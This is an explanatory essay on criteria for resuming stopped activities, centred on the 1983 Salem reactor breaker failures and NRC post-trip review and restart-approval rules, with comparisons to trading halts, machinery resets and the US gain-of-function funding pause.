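# Restart criteria after reactor trips, trading halts and research moratoria

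## What a restart criterion has to settle

A restart criterion is a condition that a stopped activity must meet before it may resume. These conditions vary widely in strictness. A share on a US exchange can trade again five minutes after an automatic pause, and nobody has to find out why its price jumped. A nuclear reactor that has shut down unexpectedly stays down until the people who run it can explain the shutdown. US funding for some virus experiments stayed frozen from October 2014 to December 2017, until the government had a policy for reviewing them.

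Each field has its own word for the stop. In nuclear power, a trip, or scram, is the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of the control rods that damp the chain reaction. *Scram*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, applies the term to both automatic shutdowns and those an operator makes by hand. On stock exchanges, a stop in trading is called a halt, and a short automatic halt in a single security is called a trading pause. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for US investors, explains that a trading pause begins once the price has stayed at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, whatever the reason for the move.

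A research moratorium suspends a kind of work. Scientists may adopt one voluntarily, or a government may impose one. A funding pause is a moratorium that works by withholding money. The virus case was partly imposed and partly voluntary. The U.S. Government (2014) withheld new money from selected gain-of-function research, in this case experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also encouraged researchers who already had grants, or who had other funders, to stop voluntarily. Officials called the measure a pause, while the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a briefing for US legislators, calls it a moratorium.

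### Why restarting needs its own condition

A stop has to be fast, so designers tie it to something an instrument can read at once, such as a temperature, a pressure or a price. It can happen without anyone knowing what is wrong. Before a restart, there is usually time to ask what happened.

Sometimes the condition for restarting is the reverse of the condition for stopping. Under the European Union's machinery regulation, opening an interlocked guard must stop the hazardous parts of a machine, and those parts must not be able to start until the guard is closed again. This works because the danger is that someone could reach past the open guard, and closing it removes that danger.

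More often the reading is only a symptom. A pump that overheated because of a worn bearing will cool down once it stops, whether or not anyone has repaired the bearing. If the restart criterion requires only a normal temperature, the pump can restart with the bearing still worn.

In 1983 the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey restarted a reactor with a fault still in place. On 22 February the protection system of Unit 1 sent a trip signal, but both breakers that should have opened stayed closed, and operators tripped the reactor by hand. Three days later, with the unit running again, both breakers failed again and operators had to intervene a second time. The NRC's record of the case, *Issue 75*, attributes the failures to excessive wear in the improperly maintained relays that receive the trip signal. After the first event the reactor was shut down, just as it would have been if the breakers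 had worked, so its condition alone did not reveal the worn relays.

That July the NRC sent a letter, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), to every company licensed to operate a nuclear plant. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable disturbance after which the reactor fails to trip. The letter called for a post-trip review, in which the company must fully understand what caused an unscheduled shutdown and how the plant's safety equipment responded before restarting the reactor. The second requirement matters as much as the first, because a company could explain why its reactor needed to trip and still overlook the breakers that had failed to trip it.

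Machinery law separates the two decisions physically. Under the European Union's regulation, releasing an emergency stop button must not start the machine. The release may "only permit restarting", and someone must then start the machine by a separate, deliberate act. A machine in automatic mode, however, may restart by itself after a stoppage if this creates no hazard. *Guidelines for Application and Use of Interlock Safety Devices* (1981), which Boeing engineers prepared for NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety, considered the same choice decades earlier. The engineers thought no firm rule could cover every machine, but they advised manual reset where there was doubt about automatic reset, because an automatic system may restore power when the worker does not expect it.

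### Five questions about any restart rule

A reset button and a national research policy have little in common on the surface, but the same five questions apply to both:

1. What must someone show before the activity resumes?
2. Who judges whether they have shown it?
3. What is the default outcome, meaning what happens if nobody makes a decision?
4. Does the activity return all at once or in stages?
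5. What happens if the activity fails the test?

For a paused share, the answer to the first question is simply that time has to pass. *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, a guide from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, states that the pause is meant to let buyers and sellers assess the situation, but nobody checks that they have. A tripped reactor needs an explanation supported by evidence, which the licensee can get by investigating. The 2014 funding pause required the adoption of a policy, a condition no laboratory could have met through its own experiments or precautions.

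A restart can happen automatically after a set time, or the decision may belong to the operator, a regulator or a funder. In the virus case, the government imposed the pause, wrote the policy that would end it and kept the power to declare it over. The head of the agency that would fund the work could, during the pause, grant exceptions for research urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

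A restart criterion also has to settle what happens if nobody acts, which is easy to overlook. If the stop expires by default, whoever wants it to last must get a decision before the time runs out. If it continues by default, whoever wants to resume must get one. A trading pause expires, while a machine with a manual reset stays off until someone presses the button. The funding pause for gain-of-function research also continued by default. The U.S. Government hoped to finish in under a year, but set no date on which funding would resume regardless. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) appeared more than two years after that goal had passed, and nobody had needed to decide to extend the pause. With a one-year expiry, funding would have resumed in October 2015 with no new policy in place.

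Restarting in stages can test whether the problem is fixed. A machine run first at low speed may reveal a remaining fault while there is less energy to do damage. Research can also resume in stages. NIH lifted the funding pause for the whole field on a single day, but each proposal covered by the new policy still needed a department-level review before it could receive money.

A failed test differs from the absence of a decision because someone has checked and found that the criterion was not met. The rule may then require a repair and a second test, refer the matter to a higher authority, or end the activity permanently. If it does none of these, the operator can repeat the test until it passes or argue for an easier one. The 2014 text sets a timetable for deliberation but doesn't specify what happens if deliberation ends without agreement.

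### A simple rule for when to resume

Behind most arguments about restarting lies a comparison of two costs. The simplest version is to resume when the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, is less than the cost of staying stopped:

*p* × *L* < *C*

In this formula, *p* is the probability that resuming leads to harm over some period, *L* is the loss if it does, and *C* is the cost of staying stopped for the same period. Judge Learned Hand gave the comparison its best-known legal form in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on whether the owner of a barge that broke adrift and sank had been careless. Under his test, the owner should have taken a precaution if its burden was less than the probability of an accident times the gravity of the injury. For a restart decision, the precaution is to stay stopped.

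In this example, whose figures are all invented, a plant has shut down because a pressure reading went too high. The choice is whether to run it or keep it shut down for the next 30 days. Each day of shutdown costs $1 million, so *C* is $30 million. An accident would cost $1 billion. The engineers think there is an 80% chance that a sensor gave a false reading and a 20% chance that a relief valve is sticking. If the sensor is at fault, running the plant for the 30 days carries a 0.1% chance of an accident. If the valve is sticking, the chance is 20%.

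| What the engineers know | Chance of accident (*p*) | Expected harm (*p* × *L*) | Cost of staying stopped (*C*) | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause unknown | 4.08% | $40.8 million | $30 million | Stay stopped |
| Sensor at fault | 0.1% | $1 million | $30 million | Resume |
| Valve sticking | 20% | $200 million | $30 million | Stay stopped and repair |

The 4.08% in the first row is the average of the probabilities for the two possible causes, weighted by how likely each cause is (0.8 × 0.1% plus 0.2 × 20%). Once engineers find the cause, the probability for that cause replaces the average. If the sensor was at fault, the probability falls to 0.1%, about a fortieth of what it was, because the engineers know more, even though the plant is unchanged. Repairing a sticking valve also lowers the probability, but does so by changing the plant.

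The pressure reading has returned to normal. That would have happened with either fault because the plant is off, so the odds are still 80 to 20. An inquiry that finds neither fault may not change the odds much either. The money the plant lost during that inquiry is not a reason to restart, since the owner cannot recover it by running the plant.

The rule adds up the costs regardless of who bears them. Suppose the owner pays for every idle day but would bear only a tenth of the cost of an accident, with the neighbours bearing the rest. While the cause is still unknown, the owner's expected loss is about $4 million if the plant restarts and $30 million if it stays shut, so restarting immediately is in the owner's interest. An official who would be blamed for an accident but pays nothing for idle days has the opposite incentive, and may keep the plant shut even after the engineers have traced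 the trouble to the sensor. It therefore matters who applies the rule. In Hand's setting, a court applied the formula after the loss and could make the careless party pay. A restart decision comes before any loss, and some losses are larger than the operator could ever pay.

The rule also ignores what can be learned by waiting, because it compares only running and standing idle. If an accident in the example cost $500 million instead of $1 billion, restarting without knowing the cause would have an expected harm of $20.4 million. That is less than the $30 million cost of staying idle, so under the rule the plant would restart at once. But suppose a three-day inspection, costing $3 million in lost output, would identify the cause for certain. There is a 20% chance that it would find a sticking valve, and even if the plant then stayed idle for the other 27 days, that would add only $5.4 million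 on average. The small risk that remains if the sensor was at fault adds $0.4 million. Inspecting first would therefore have an expected cost of about $8.8 million, less than half that of restarting without knowing the cause.

Economists call this gain quasi-option value. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea in 1974. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. An operator can reverse a restart by stopping again, but cannot reverse any accident that happens first. Stopping does not by itself provide the chance to learn. If the imaginary plant stands idle for 30 days and nobody inspects it, the owner has spent $30 million and the chance of an accident in the next 30 days of running is still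 4.08%.

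## How a plant decides to restart after a trip

Public Service Electric and Gas, the company that ran Salem, reviewed the trip of 22 February 1983 but missed that both breakers had failed, although the plant's computer had recorded the evidence. The NRC wrote its guidance on restarting after a trip largely because of that oversight.

### What the first review missed

Both Salem trips came during start-up. In the first, a power supply inside the plant failed to switch over, which set off many alarms and left the operators without some of their equipment and indicators. They spent 20 to 30 seconds working out the state of the plant before the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator at the switch accidentally pulled its handle off and had to put it back. Meanwhile, the water in a steam generator happened to fall far enough to trigger the automatic trip signal at almost the same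 time as the manual trip. The reactor shut down, and nobody noticed that the automatic signal had failed to open the breakers.

The breakers' design helped hide the fault. Opening either of the two breakers trips the reactor, and each has two devices that can open it. The automatic signal acts only through the undervoltage trip attachment, the relay whose wear caused the failures. A manual trip also acts through the shunt trip attachment, so an operator could still open a breaker by hand when the undervoltage attachment had stuck.

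On 25 February an operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds after the automatic trip signal. William Dircks, the NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners in *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) that the operators took about half an hour to recognise that the protection system had failed. An NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led the company to look again at the computer printout from 22 February. Nobody had realised until then that the breakers had also failed that day.

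The company had earlier warnings. A breaker at Salem's other reactor, Unit 2, failed a test in August 1982, and one failed to open during a real trip on 6 January 1983. The company blamed the January failure on dirt and corrosion. It had the undervoltage attachments on that breaker and on all of Unit 1's trip breakers cleaned, lubricated and adjusted under the supervision of a representative of Westinghouse, the manufacturer. Both Unit 1 breakers worked properly on 20 February but failed two days later. The NRC staff later listed corrosion from improper lubrication in January among the possible contributors, so the repair may have made the problem worse. The company had classified the January work as unrelated to safety, so its quality assurance staff never reviewed it.

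Salem's managers reviewed every trip, but they had no formal procedure for doing so. In Generic Letter 83-28, dated 8 July 1983, the NRC asked every licensee to report under oath, within 120 days, how far its practice already met the new requirements and when it would fix any shortfall. A licensee could propose an alternative if it gave a safety basis. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, asked for an extension to the end of February 1984, but the NRC refused.

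Each company wrote its own procedure. The NRC staff combined the best features of the first replies into a set of guidelines, which they described as a "good practices" approach. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*, in which the staff judged Salem's revised procedure, sets out those guidelines.

### Rebuilding the event

A post-trip review begins once the reactor is stable, so it does not distract the operators from watching the plant. Boston Edison's *Post Trip Reviews* (1984), the procedure for the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, assigns an assistant to collect computer logs and charts of reactor power, feedwater flow, pressure and water level. The assistant also takes a statement from each person involved. The people who were on duty may not hand over to the next shift until they have given enough information.

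The reviewers then put the events in order, sometimes to within thousandths of a second. Mills (1983), in *Response to Generic Letter 83-28*, described the computer for TVA's Watts Bar plant, then under construction in Tennessee. It could put events in the right order if they were at least four milliseconds apart. It would also record reactor power every 2.5 seconds, from two minutes before a trip to three minutes after.

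Tests at Salem in March 1983 showed that a signal lasting less than 10 milliseconds could set off the trip alarm and leave an entry on the printout, yet be too short to open the breakers. Such an entry could therefore record a harmless brief signal or a serious failure. To tell them apart, a reviewer had to know how quickly each piece of equipment should respond. The NRC staff doubted that Salem's operators knew this well enough, even after training on the February events. The company agreed that a supervisor who specialised in instruments and controls would read every such printout before a restart.

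Next, the reviewers compare the plant's behaviour with its final safety analysis report, in which the licensee sets out how the plant should respond to disturbances and accidents. At Pilgrim, the shift technical advisor, an engineer who supports the operators, makes this comparison. The advisor checks figures such as the highest reactor pressure and the lowest water level, and must immediately tell the engineer in charge of the shift if any fall outside the analysis. Another US plant's procedure, *Post Trip Review* (1988), lists a normal range for each reading. Reviewers there must explain, for example, any pressure below 1,800 or above 2,275 pounds per square inch in the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water.

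The NRC's guidelines also require licensees to preserve the physical evidence an independent assessor would need. Salem had not done this. Shortly after the second event, workers lubricated all but one of the failed attachments, and after that nobody could reproduce the failure. Damage later made the remaining one useless for inspection.

The last step is to find the cause and correct it. The 1988 procedure defines a cause as the "root initiator of an event", something whose correction minimises the chance of a repeat. This root cause lies further back than the immediate reason for the trip. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2*, an advocacy group's guide to NRC reports, describes a trip at Unit 2 of Sequoyah, another TVA plant in Tennessee. Operators shut the reactor down by hand from 25% power because their instruments indicated a loss of vacuum in the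 condenser, which turns used steam back into water. The reading explains why they acted, but to find the root cause, reviewers would have to learn why the vacuum was lost, or why an instrument wrongly showed that it was.

### Four criteria and two people who must agree

The NRC staff's guidelines give four restart criteria:

1. The review team has determined the root cause of the trip and the sequence of events.
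2. The licensee has taken near-term action to correct the cause.
3. The team has analysed the event and found that the major safety systems responded within specified limits.
4. The review has not revealed a potential safety concern, such as a root cause that occurs much more often than expected.

After Salem's first trip, the company could have met the first two criteria by tracing the trip to the failed power supply and repairing it. But the breakers had not responded to the automatic signal, so the third criterion would have stopped an ordinary restart. The two breaker failures at Unit 2 in the previous six months would have raised a concern under the fourth.

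If any of the four criteria is unmet, the plant's operations review committee, or a group with similar authority and experience, must assess the event independently. The guidelines set no further test for the committee, so a plant can restart with one of the criteria still unmet as long as people outside the original review team have examined the case.

At least two people carry out the original review. The team leader must be a manager at the level of shift supervisor or above who holds, or has held, a senior reactor operator's licence for that plant. The second person is a shift technical advisor or an engineer with special training in how a plant behaves during a disturbance. Both must agree before the plant restarts. If either refuses, the reactor stays shut down until the committee has reviewed the trip.

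This rule gives the engineer a temporary veto over a more senior colleague. The guidelines set no date after which silence counts as agreement, so if nobody refers a disagreement to the committee, the reactor stays shut down by default.

### How two plants divide the decision

Boston Edison's procedure for Pilgrim sorts trips into three types. A trip is Type 1 if the staff positively know the cause, they have corrected it or are correcting it, and all the important equipment worked. Type 2 is the same except that some important equipment malfunctioned, and either repairs are under way or the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence) allow it to start anyway. A trip is Type 3 if the staff do not positively know the cause, they cannot readily correct a malfunction, the technical specifications forbid a start, or the plant's behaviour went outside the safety analysis.

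For Types 1 and 2, Pilgrim's nuclear operations manager may authorise the restart, and the review committee considers the case at its next scheduled meeting, which may be after the reactor has restarted. For Type 3, the manager must convene the committee first. The chief operations engineer also takes over the investigation until the staff have determined the cause and the corrective action.

The 1988 procedure has only two types of trip. A trip is Type I if the staff have positively identified and corrected both its cause and any malfunction of important equipment, and have identified any limits that the technical specifications impose. The shift supervisor can then decide to restart with the operations superintendent's agreement. Every other trip is Type II, and the duty plant manager decides whether to restart. If the staff have not found the cause within eight hours, the operations superintendent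 and the head of the technical advisors must also review the case.

The 1988 procedure is stricter than Pilgrim's about repairs. Under the 1988 procedure, staff must finish a correction before the manager authorises the restart, or refer the decision to a higher level. At Pilgrim, the manager may authorise the restart while the correction is still in progress. Pilgrim's procedure is stricter when the cause is unknown, because a committee must meet before the restart. Under the 1988 procedure, one manager makes that decision, and the completed review goes to an independent engineering group, which does not have to respond before the restart.

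Mills reported that the shift engineer at Sequoyah could restart the reactor once satisfied about the cause of the trip, the correction and the equipment, and that the plant's committee reviewed the case afterwards. TVA expected Watts Bar to follow Sequoyah's practice closely. According to Dircks, Salem's new procedure of March 1983 let the operations manager authorise an ordinary restart but required the general manager to decide unclear cases after a committee review.

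| Plant procedure | Cause known and equipment worked | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoyah, 1983 | Shift engineer | Shift engineer, after further investigation and recommendations |
| Salem, March 1983 | Operations manager | General manager, after a committee review |
| Pilgrim, 1984 | Nuclear operations manager | Nuclear operations manager, after a committee review |
| OP-100-012 (*Post Trip Review*), 1988 | Shift supervisor, with the operations superintendent's agreement | Duty plant manager |

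An obvious weakness of Sequoyah's arrangement is that the shift engineer, who runs the plant when it trips, may have to judge a response that included their own decisions. Mills answered that plant management normally heard about every trip and followed the assessment, so the engineer had outside advice. But the engineer could overrule that advice, which makes it a weaker check than the second signature in the NRC's guidelines.

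Pilgrim's Type 2 is also less strict than the guidelines. If safety equipment malfunctioned during a trip, the third criterion may not be met even if the staff know why the equipment malfunctioned. The guidelines would then require an independent assessment before the restart, whereas Pilgrim's manager could restart and leave the committee to review the case later. A breaker failure like Salem's could have counted as Type 2 if the staff believed they knew its cause and had begun repairs. Salem's managers believed this about the breaker at Unit 2 in January 1983.

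### The NRC is told but does not sign off

After an ordinary trip in the United States, the licensee authorises the restart. It has to tell the NRC about the trip, but it doesn't need the NRC's permission to restart the reactor.

Section 50.72 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, requires a licensee to notify the NRC within four hours if the protection system acts while the reactor is critical (sustaining a chain reaction). Planned tests are exempt. The licensee must also immediately report the results of later evaluations and any plant behaviour it does not understand. If the NRC asks, the licensee must keep an open line to the agency's operations centre. The rule as it stood in July 2026 did not require the NRC to approve the restart. Part 53, a newer set of rules for commercial nuclear plants, sets the same four-hour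 limit.

The *Licensee event report system* in the Code of Federal Regulations allows a plant 60 days after discovering an event to submit a fuller written report. A reactor with a simple fault may have been running again for weeks by then.

The NRC has more influence before a trip, when it reviews the plant's procedure. When its staff examined Salem's new rules in 1983, they asked why the general manager, who was responsible for the whole plant, did not authorise every restart. The company replied that he or his assistant would always hear about a trip and could redirect the operations manager. The staff accepted this, and their later safety evaluation again left the final decision with the operations manager. Some events require the NRC's agreement before the plant can restart. Salem needed it in 1983, when the NRC staff concluded that the company had identified and resolved the underlying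 causes.

Resetting the protection system is separate from authorising a restart, as with a machine's emergency stop. IEEE 603, an engineering standard for safety systems in nuclear plants, requires a deliberate operator action to return those systems to normal, though some parts reset on their own. At Salem, the switches that compared each sensor reading with its trip level returned to normal as soon as the reading did, but a completed trip stayed locked in. The NRC staff reviewed the reset design after the 1983 events and accepted it.

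### When nobody finds the cause

Sometimes investigators have a likely explanation that they can't confirm. All four plant procedures treat this case differently from an ordinary trip, but none forbids a restart. At Pilgrim, staff enter the "probable cause" on the report form, but unless they positively know the cause, the trip is Type 3 and goes to the committee. None of the procedures specifies how probable an explanation must be, or what evidence can make up for the remaining doubt.

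The Salem plant restarted with only a probable explanation for why its breakers had stuck, although the reasons for the trips were clear. On 1 March 1983 the company told the NRC that a lever in the undervoltage attachment had jammed for lack of lubrication, and Westinghouse agreed. The NRC's inspection found several possible contributors, including dirt, wear, corrosion and more frequent use than the designers had intended. Dircks's report called wear from frequent use "the most probable cause" and added that poor maintenance would have hastened the failure.

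The NRC staff could accept this uncertainty because all the contributors they had first identified developed as an attachment aged, so a new one would probably work properly whichever of them was to blame. The company fitted new attachments to all four Unit 1 breakers. The manufacturer tested each attachment 25 times before installation, and the company tested it ten more times afterwards, at 30-minute intervals. The company then timed the breaker's response to a signal sent through the protection system.

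Replacing a part removes only the causes of failure in that part. Engineers at the Franklin Research Center, a laboratory working for the NRC, examined a failed attachment and found a second way the breakers could have stuck. A worn spring weakened the attachment's push, and the breaker might need a harder push than normal. Westinghouse expected a new breaker to need no more than 31 ounces of force. On 17 March, three days after the company reported completing its tests, the laboratory measured 38 ounces on one of the Unit 1 breakers. The staff therefore required the company to measure all the breakers before restarting and confirm that each opened with 31 ounces or less. They also wanted each attachment to push with at least twice the force its breaker needed.

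The tests alone would have been weak evidence. If an attachment failed on 8% of attempts, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing 35 tests in a row, assuming every attempt carried the same risk. A device that trips a reactor has to be far more reliable than that. The old breakers had worked on 20 February, two days before they failed. The company promised a longer test of 2,000 operations on one breaker, 1,000 of them through the undervoltage attachment. Passing all 1,000 would be good evidence, on the same assumption, that the attachment failed less than about 0.3% of the time. The NRC did not require this test before the restart and relied on the new parts, the shorter tests and regular checks once the plant was running.

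The staff also told the company to reject any attachment that failed even once during testing. An earlier version of the company's test programme had called for 10, 40 or 50 operations of the breaker, depending on how many times the attachment failed, so an attachment could fail and still qualify after enough further successes. The NRC's consultant called any failure "wholly inappropriate" for this device because a single one indicated a severe problem in the mechanism, and the staff agreed.

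Salem's probable cause was therefore acceptable only if the remedy worked for every remaining explanation and later checks could reveal a mistake. Those conditions would be hard to meet if a reactor tripped on a brief signal that left no damaged part to examine. The staff could replace the suspect instrument and watch it more closely, but that would not fix a fault elsewhere in the circuit. Under the Pilgrim procedure, the committee would have to weigh the possibility of such a fault without a fixed standard.

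### The cost of staying shut

A reactor earns nothing while it is shut, and the people who decide when to restart it work for the company that loses the money. There is reason to doubt that they will search hard for a fault that would keep the plant shut longer. The second signature and the review committee only partly address this. Both can guard against one person's haste, but the technical advisor and the committee members usually work for the same company as the shift supervisor.

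Salem is ambiguous evidence for this objection. Dircks's report describes a company with no formal review procedure, poor records of which equipment mattered for safety, and operators who neither understood nor trusted some of their indicators. It gives no sign that anyone saw the breaker failure on 22 February and ignored it to save money. But a company can also save money, without anyone being dishonest on the night of a trip, by never building the system that would have found the fault. Dircks noted that the company had responded to outside criticism in the past but had not managed to run a strong self-assessment programme.

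The company also had a financial reason to review the first trip properly. On 28 March, 31 days after the second failure, Unit 1 was still shut, and the NRC was still working through a list of problems, from the breakers to the company's purchasing procedures. If the company had read the printout carefully on 22 February, it would have kept the reactor shut for repairs, but probably for much less than a month. This incentive works only if the fault is discovered. A company that restarts with a hidden fault and has no second failure loses no money from its poor review, and may conclude that the review was good enough.

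Requiring the NRC to approve every restart would take the decision away from the company, which loses money while the reactor is shut, and give it to officials who lose nothing by keeping a sound reactor shut and who know less about the plant than its own engineers. Salem suggests a less drastic check. The NRC team there exposed the first breaker failure without taking over the review. It asked questions, and the company found the answer in its own records within a day.

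That check depends on inspectors having time to ask. In February 2026 the NRC staff proposed changes to the agency's basic inspection programme that could cut annual direct inspection hours at US nuclear plants by 38%, according to *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (Nuclear News, 2026). The figure covers inspections of all kinds, so the effect on post-trip reviews could be larger or smaller. But since licensees decide on ordinary restarts themselves, fewer inspections would give the NRC fewer chances to catch something a review had missed.

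## When the regulator must agree to a reactor restart

A US company needs the NRC's approval to restart its reactor if the reactor exceeds a safety limit, if the NRC orders the plant to stay shut, or if the company promises not to restart without that approval. The NRC also has a special oversight process for plants that shut down because of poor performance or a serious event. A single shutdown can involve several of these.

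### Four routes, two of them binding

*Technical specifications*, section 50.36 of the federal rules in the eCFR, defines a safety limit as a bound on an important quantity in the reactor, set to protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must shut it down, tell the NRC, and record the cause and the reasons for its corrective action. The licensee may not run the reactor again until the NRC authorises it. The rule sets no deadline for the NRC's answer, so the reactor stays shut down by default.

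Designers set trip levels so that the reactor shuts down before it reaches a safety limit, so restarting after an ordinary trip does not require the NRC's permission. If the automatic protection fails, the same section requires the licensee to take "appropriate action", which may include a shutdown, but it does not bar a restart. Under the rule as it stood in July 2026, restarting after a breaker failure like Salem's would not require the NRC's approval unless the reactor had also exceeded a safety limit. The requirement depends on what happened to the reactor, so a company that badly misunderstood its own equipment might not need approval to restart.

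The NRC can close that gap with an order. Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) allows the agency to suspend or modify a licence for cause. An order binds the licensee and can list what it must do before restarting, although the licensee may ask for a hearing.

A confirmatory action letter is milder than an order. The NRC uses it to record what a licensee has already agreed to do. The licensee's only legal obligation under the letter is to tell the NRC if it departs from the agreement. A company that did not do what it had agreed could expect an order soon afterwards, so few have much to gain by breaking the agreement. A letter is also quicker, because the company has little reason to contest something it has accepted.

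A company that shuts down a reactor voluntarily may therefore need the regulator's approval to restart it. *NRC's Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), examined three plants that their own licensees had shut down in the 1990s: Millstone, Cooper and, for a second time, Salem. None of them could restart without the NRC's approval.

Chapter 0350 of the NRC's inspection manual, *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition Due to Significant Performance* (2023), describes the special oversight process. The manual contains instructions for the agency's staff and puts no legal duty on the licensee. If a plant under Chapter 0350 has to stay shut, the obligation comes from an order, or in practice from a letter.

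| Route | What starts it | Legally binding on the licensee? | Who agrees to the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The reactor exceeds a limit set in its licence | Yes | The NRC |
| Order | The NRC finds cause to suspend or modify the licence | Yes | NRC staff, or the commissioners if the order came from them |
| Confirmatory action letter | The licensee agrees to take certain steps first | No, apart from the duty to report a departure | The head of the NRC's regional office, with two senior officials |
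| Chapter 0350 | A shutdown over poor performance or a serious event | Not by itself | As for the order or letter that accompanies it |

### Salem, 1983

Public Service Electric and Gas promised to keep Salem's Unit 1 shut down until the company had resolved the problems behind the breaker failures. Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling, and the NRC held it to the same conditions.

Dircks listed four issues about equipment, three about the operators and nine about management. The equipment issues were the breakers' safety classification, the cause of the failure, testing and maintenance. The operator issues were the procedure for a failed trip, training, and how the crew had responded. The management issues ranged from purchasing and work orders to how promptly the company reported events. The company's own report to the NRC had eleven management items, and the two extra items were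 preventive maintenance and a safety review group.

The staff divided the work into short-term actions, which the company had to finish before start-up, and long-term ones. Before restarting, for example, the company had to confirm in writing that its new trip attachments included design changes Westinghouse had made in 1971 and 1973. It had six months after start-up to work out how many times a breaker could safely operate and how often to replace it.

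Issues other than hardware held up the decision. The company reported on 14 March that it had completed its short-term breaker tests, and the staff accepted them. But when the NRC's five commissioners met on 14 April, they did not vote on the restart, because they considered some issues unresolved, including management and training. NRC's *Discussion/Possible Vote on Restart of Salem Units 1 and 2* (1983), the transcript of their next meeting on 26 April, records them trying to establish whether they could trust the company's paperwork.

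The commissioners wanted to know how many jobs besides the January breaker repair the company had wrongly classed as unrelated to safety. The company had searched between 15,000 and 16,000 work orders, going back to 1981. Staff had misclassified 35 of them under the rules in force at the time. The company then broadened its definition to include any component of a safety-related system, and the number rose to 873. It found documentation for all but 34, for which it had to repeat tests or replace seals.

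Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, told the commissioners that the 35 errors were minor except for the one involving the breakers. Commissioner Thomas Roberts observed that the errors amounted to about 0.2% of the total. That rate is low for a filing system, but it gives the error about the breakers, which shut down the reactor, the same weight as a minor one.

Other evidence was weaker. Richard Starostecki, another NRC official, said the company claimed to have tested equipment after the Unit 2 breaker failure of 6 January, but inspectors could not find the records. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky pointed out that only minutes before the meeting he had received a long letter from the company answering questions about the accuracy of earlier statements. The staff had reviewed it the previous day. Commissioner James Asselstine doubted that an outside consultant had enough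 time to review the company's management thoroughly.

By then Unit 1 had been shut for 60 days. The staff issued their safety evaluation on 28 April, which cleared the way for the restart. The next day the NRC rejected a petition from New Jersey's Public Advocate, a state official, to keep the plant shut until the company had taken a list of further actions. The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000 for starting the plant with broken breakers, its largest fine up to that time, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

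### Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1989

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down both units at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Because the problem was the operators' conduct, replacing a part could not resolve it. Unit 2 restarted in spring 1989 and Unit 3 late that year.

Congress asked its audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), how the NRC was deciding whether to let the plant restart. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) found the NRC's actions reasonable. The NRC had approved the company's corrective plan, carried out several inspections and obtained independent reviews. One review agreed that the plant could restart once the company had made certain changes to equipment and procedures. The NRC and the company had also held nine meetings at which the public could comment.

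But the NRC had no criteria for what it or a company should do after such a shutdown. It had assembled a sensible process for this plant, but nothing obliged it to do the same for the next one. Without criteria, Philadelphia Electric could complete its plan and still not know whether the NRC would accept that its operators and managers had changed.

The NRC had told the company to reduce its backlog of outstanding repairs, which the agency could count. When the company looked more closely, it found that the backlog was longer than it had thought, but by March 1989 it had cut it significantly. A shorter backlog is evidence that managers are paying attention to the plant, but it does not show whether operators will stay awake on the night shift. After Peach Bottom, the NRC began to allow inspections without advance notice.

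### How Chapter 0350 works

Chapter 0350 now provides much of the structure that GAO found missing. The current edition dates from October 2023, and NRC (2026) still listed it in August 2026.

A plant in the lowest band of the NRC's performance ratings enters the process automatically. In other cases the head of the regional office decides, with the agreement of the director of reactor regulation. The decision depends heavily on how well the licensee understands its problems. Ordinary oversight may be enough if the licensee knows what went wrong and has a suitable plan, but the NRC is more likely to step in if the licensee is still discovering problems.

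The regional head then appoints an oversight panel. A senior regional official usually chairs it, with a vice-chair from headquarters, and the members include the NRC's senior resident inspector, who works at the plant. A quorum is the chair or vice-chair plus three other members, at least one of them from headquarters. The panel reviews the previous four quarters of operation and draws up a restart checklist.

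Each entry on the checklist gives the issue, its root cause, the corrective action, the people responsible and the inspection report that supports closing it. A separate document explains why the issue is on the list. The NRC grades safety problems green, white, yellow or red in ascending order of risk, and any problem graded white or higher belongs on the list, even if it is unrelated to the shutdown. So does a failure by managers to stop an earlier serious problem from recurring. The list also includes any condition that leaves the NRC without assurance that the licensee "can or will" operate without undue risk.

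The regional head approves the first version of the checklist, and the panel's chair approves additions. The staff also try to agree with the licensee on the items. Some corrective work can wait until after the restart, but the panel must record why it allowed the delay.

Inspectors carry out as much of their normal programme as they can while the plant is shut down, and add special inspections for checklist items that the normal ones would not settle. The licensee also commissions an outside evaluation of its safety culture, meaning the priority its staff and managers give to safety in practice. The panel assesses this evaluation and may carry out its own. Near the end, an NRC team inspects the whole plant's readiness, and the agency considers keeping inspectors there around the clock during start-up.

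Public meetings take place during the inspections, normally at least once a quarter. The last should be near the plant, after the other checks are complete and always before the date of authorisation. The panel considers comments from residents, state officials and tribal governments, but none of them has a veto.

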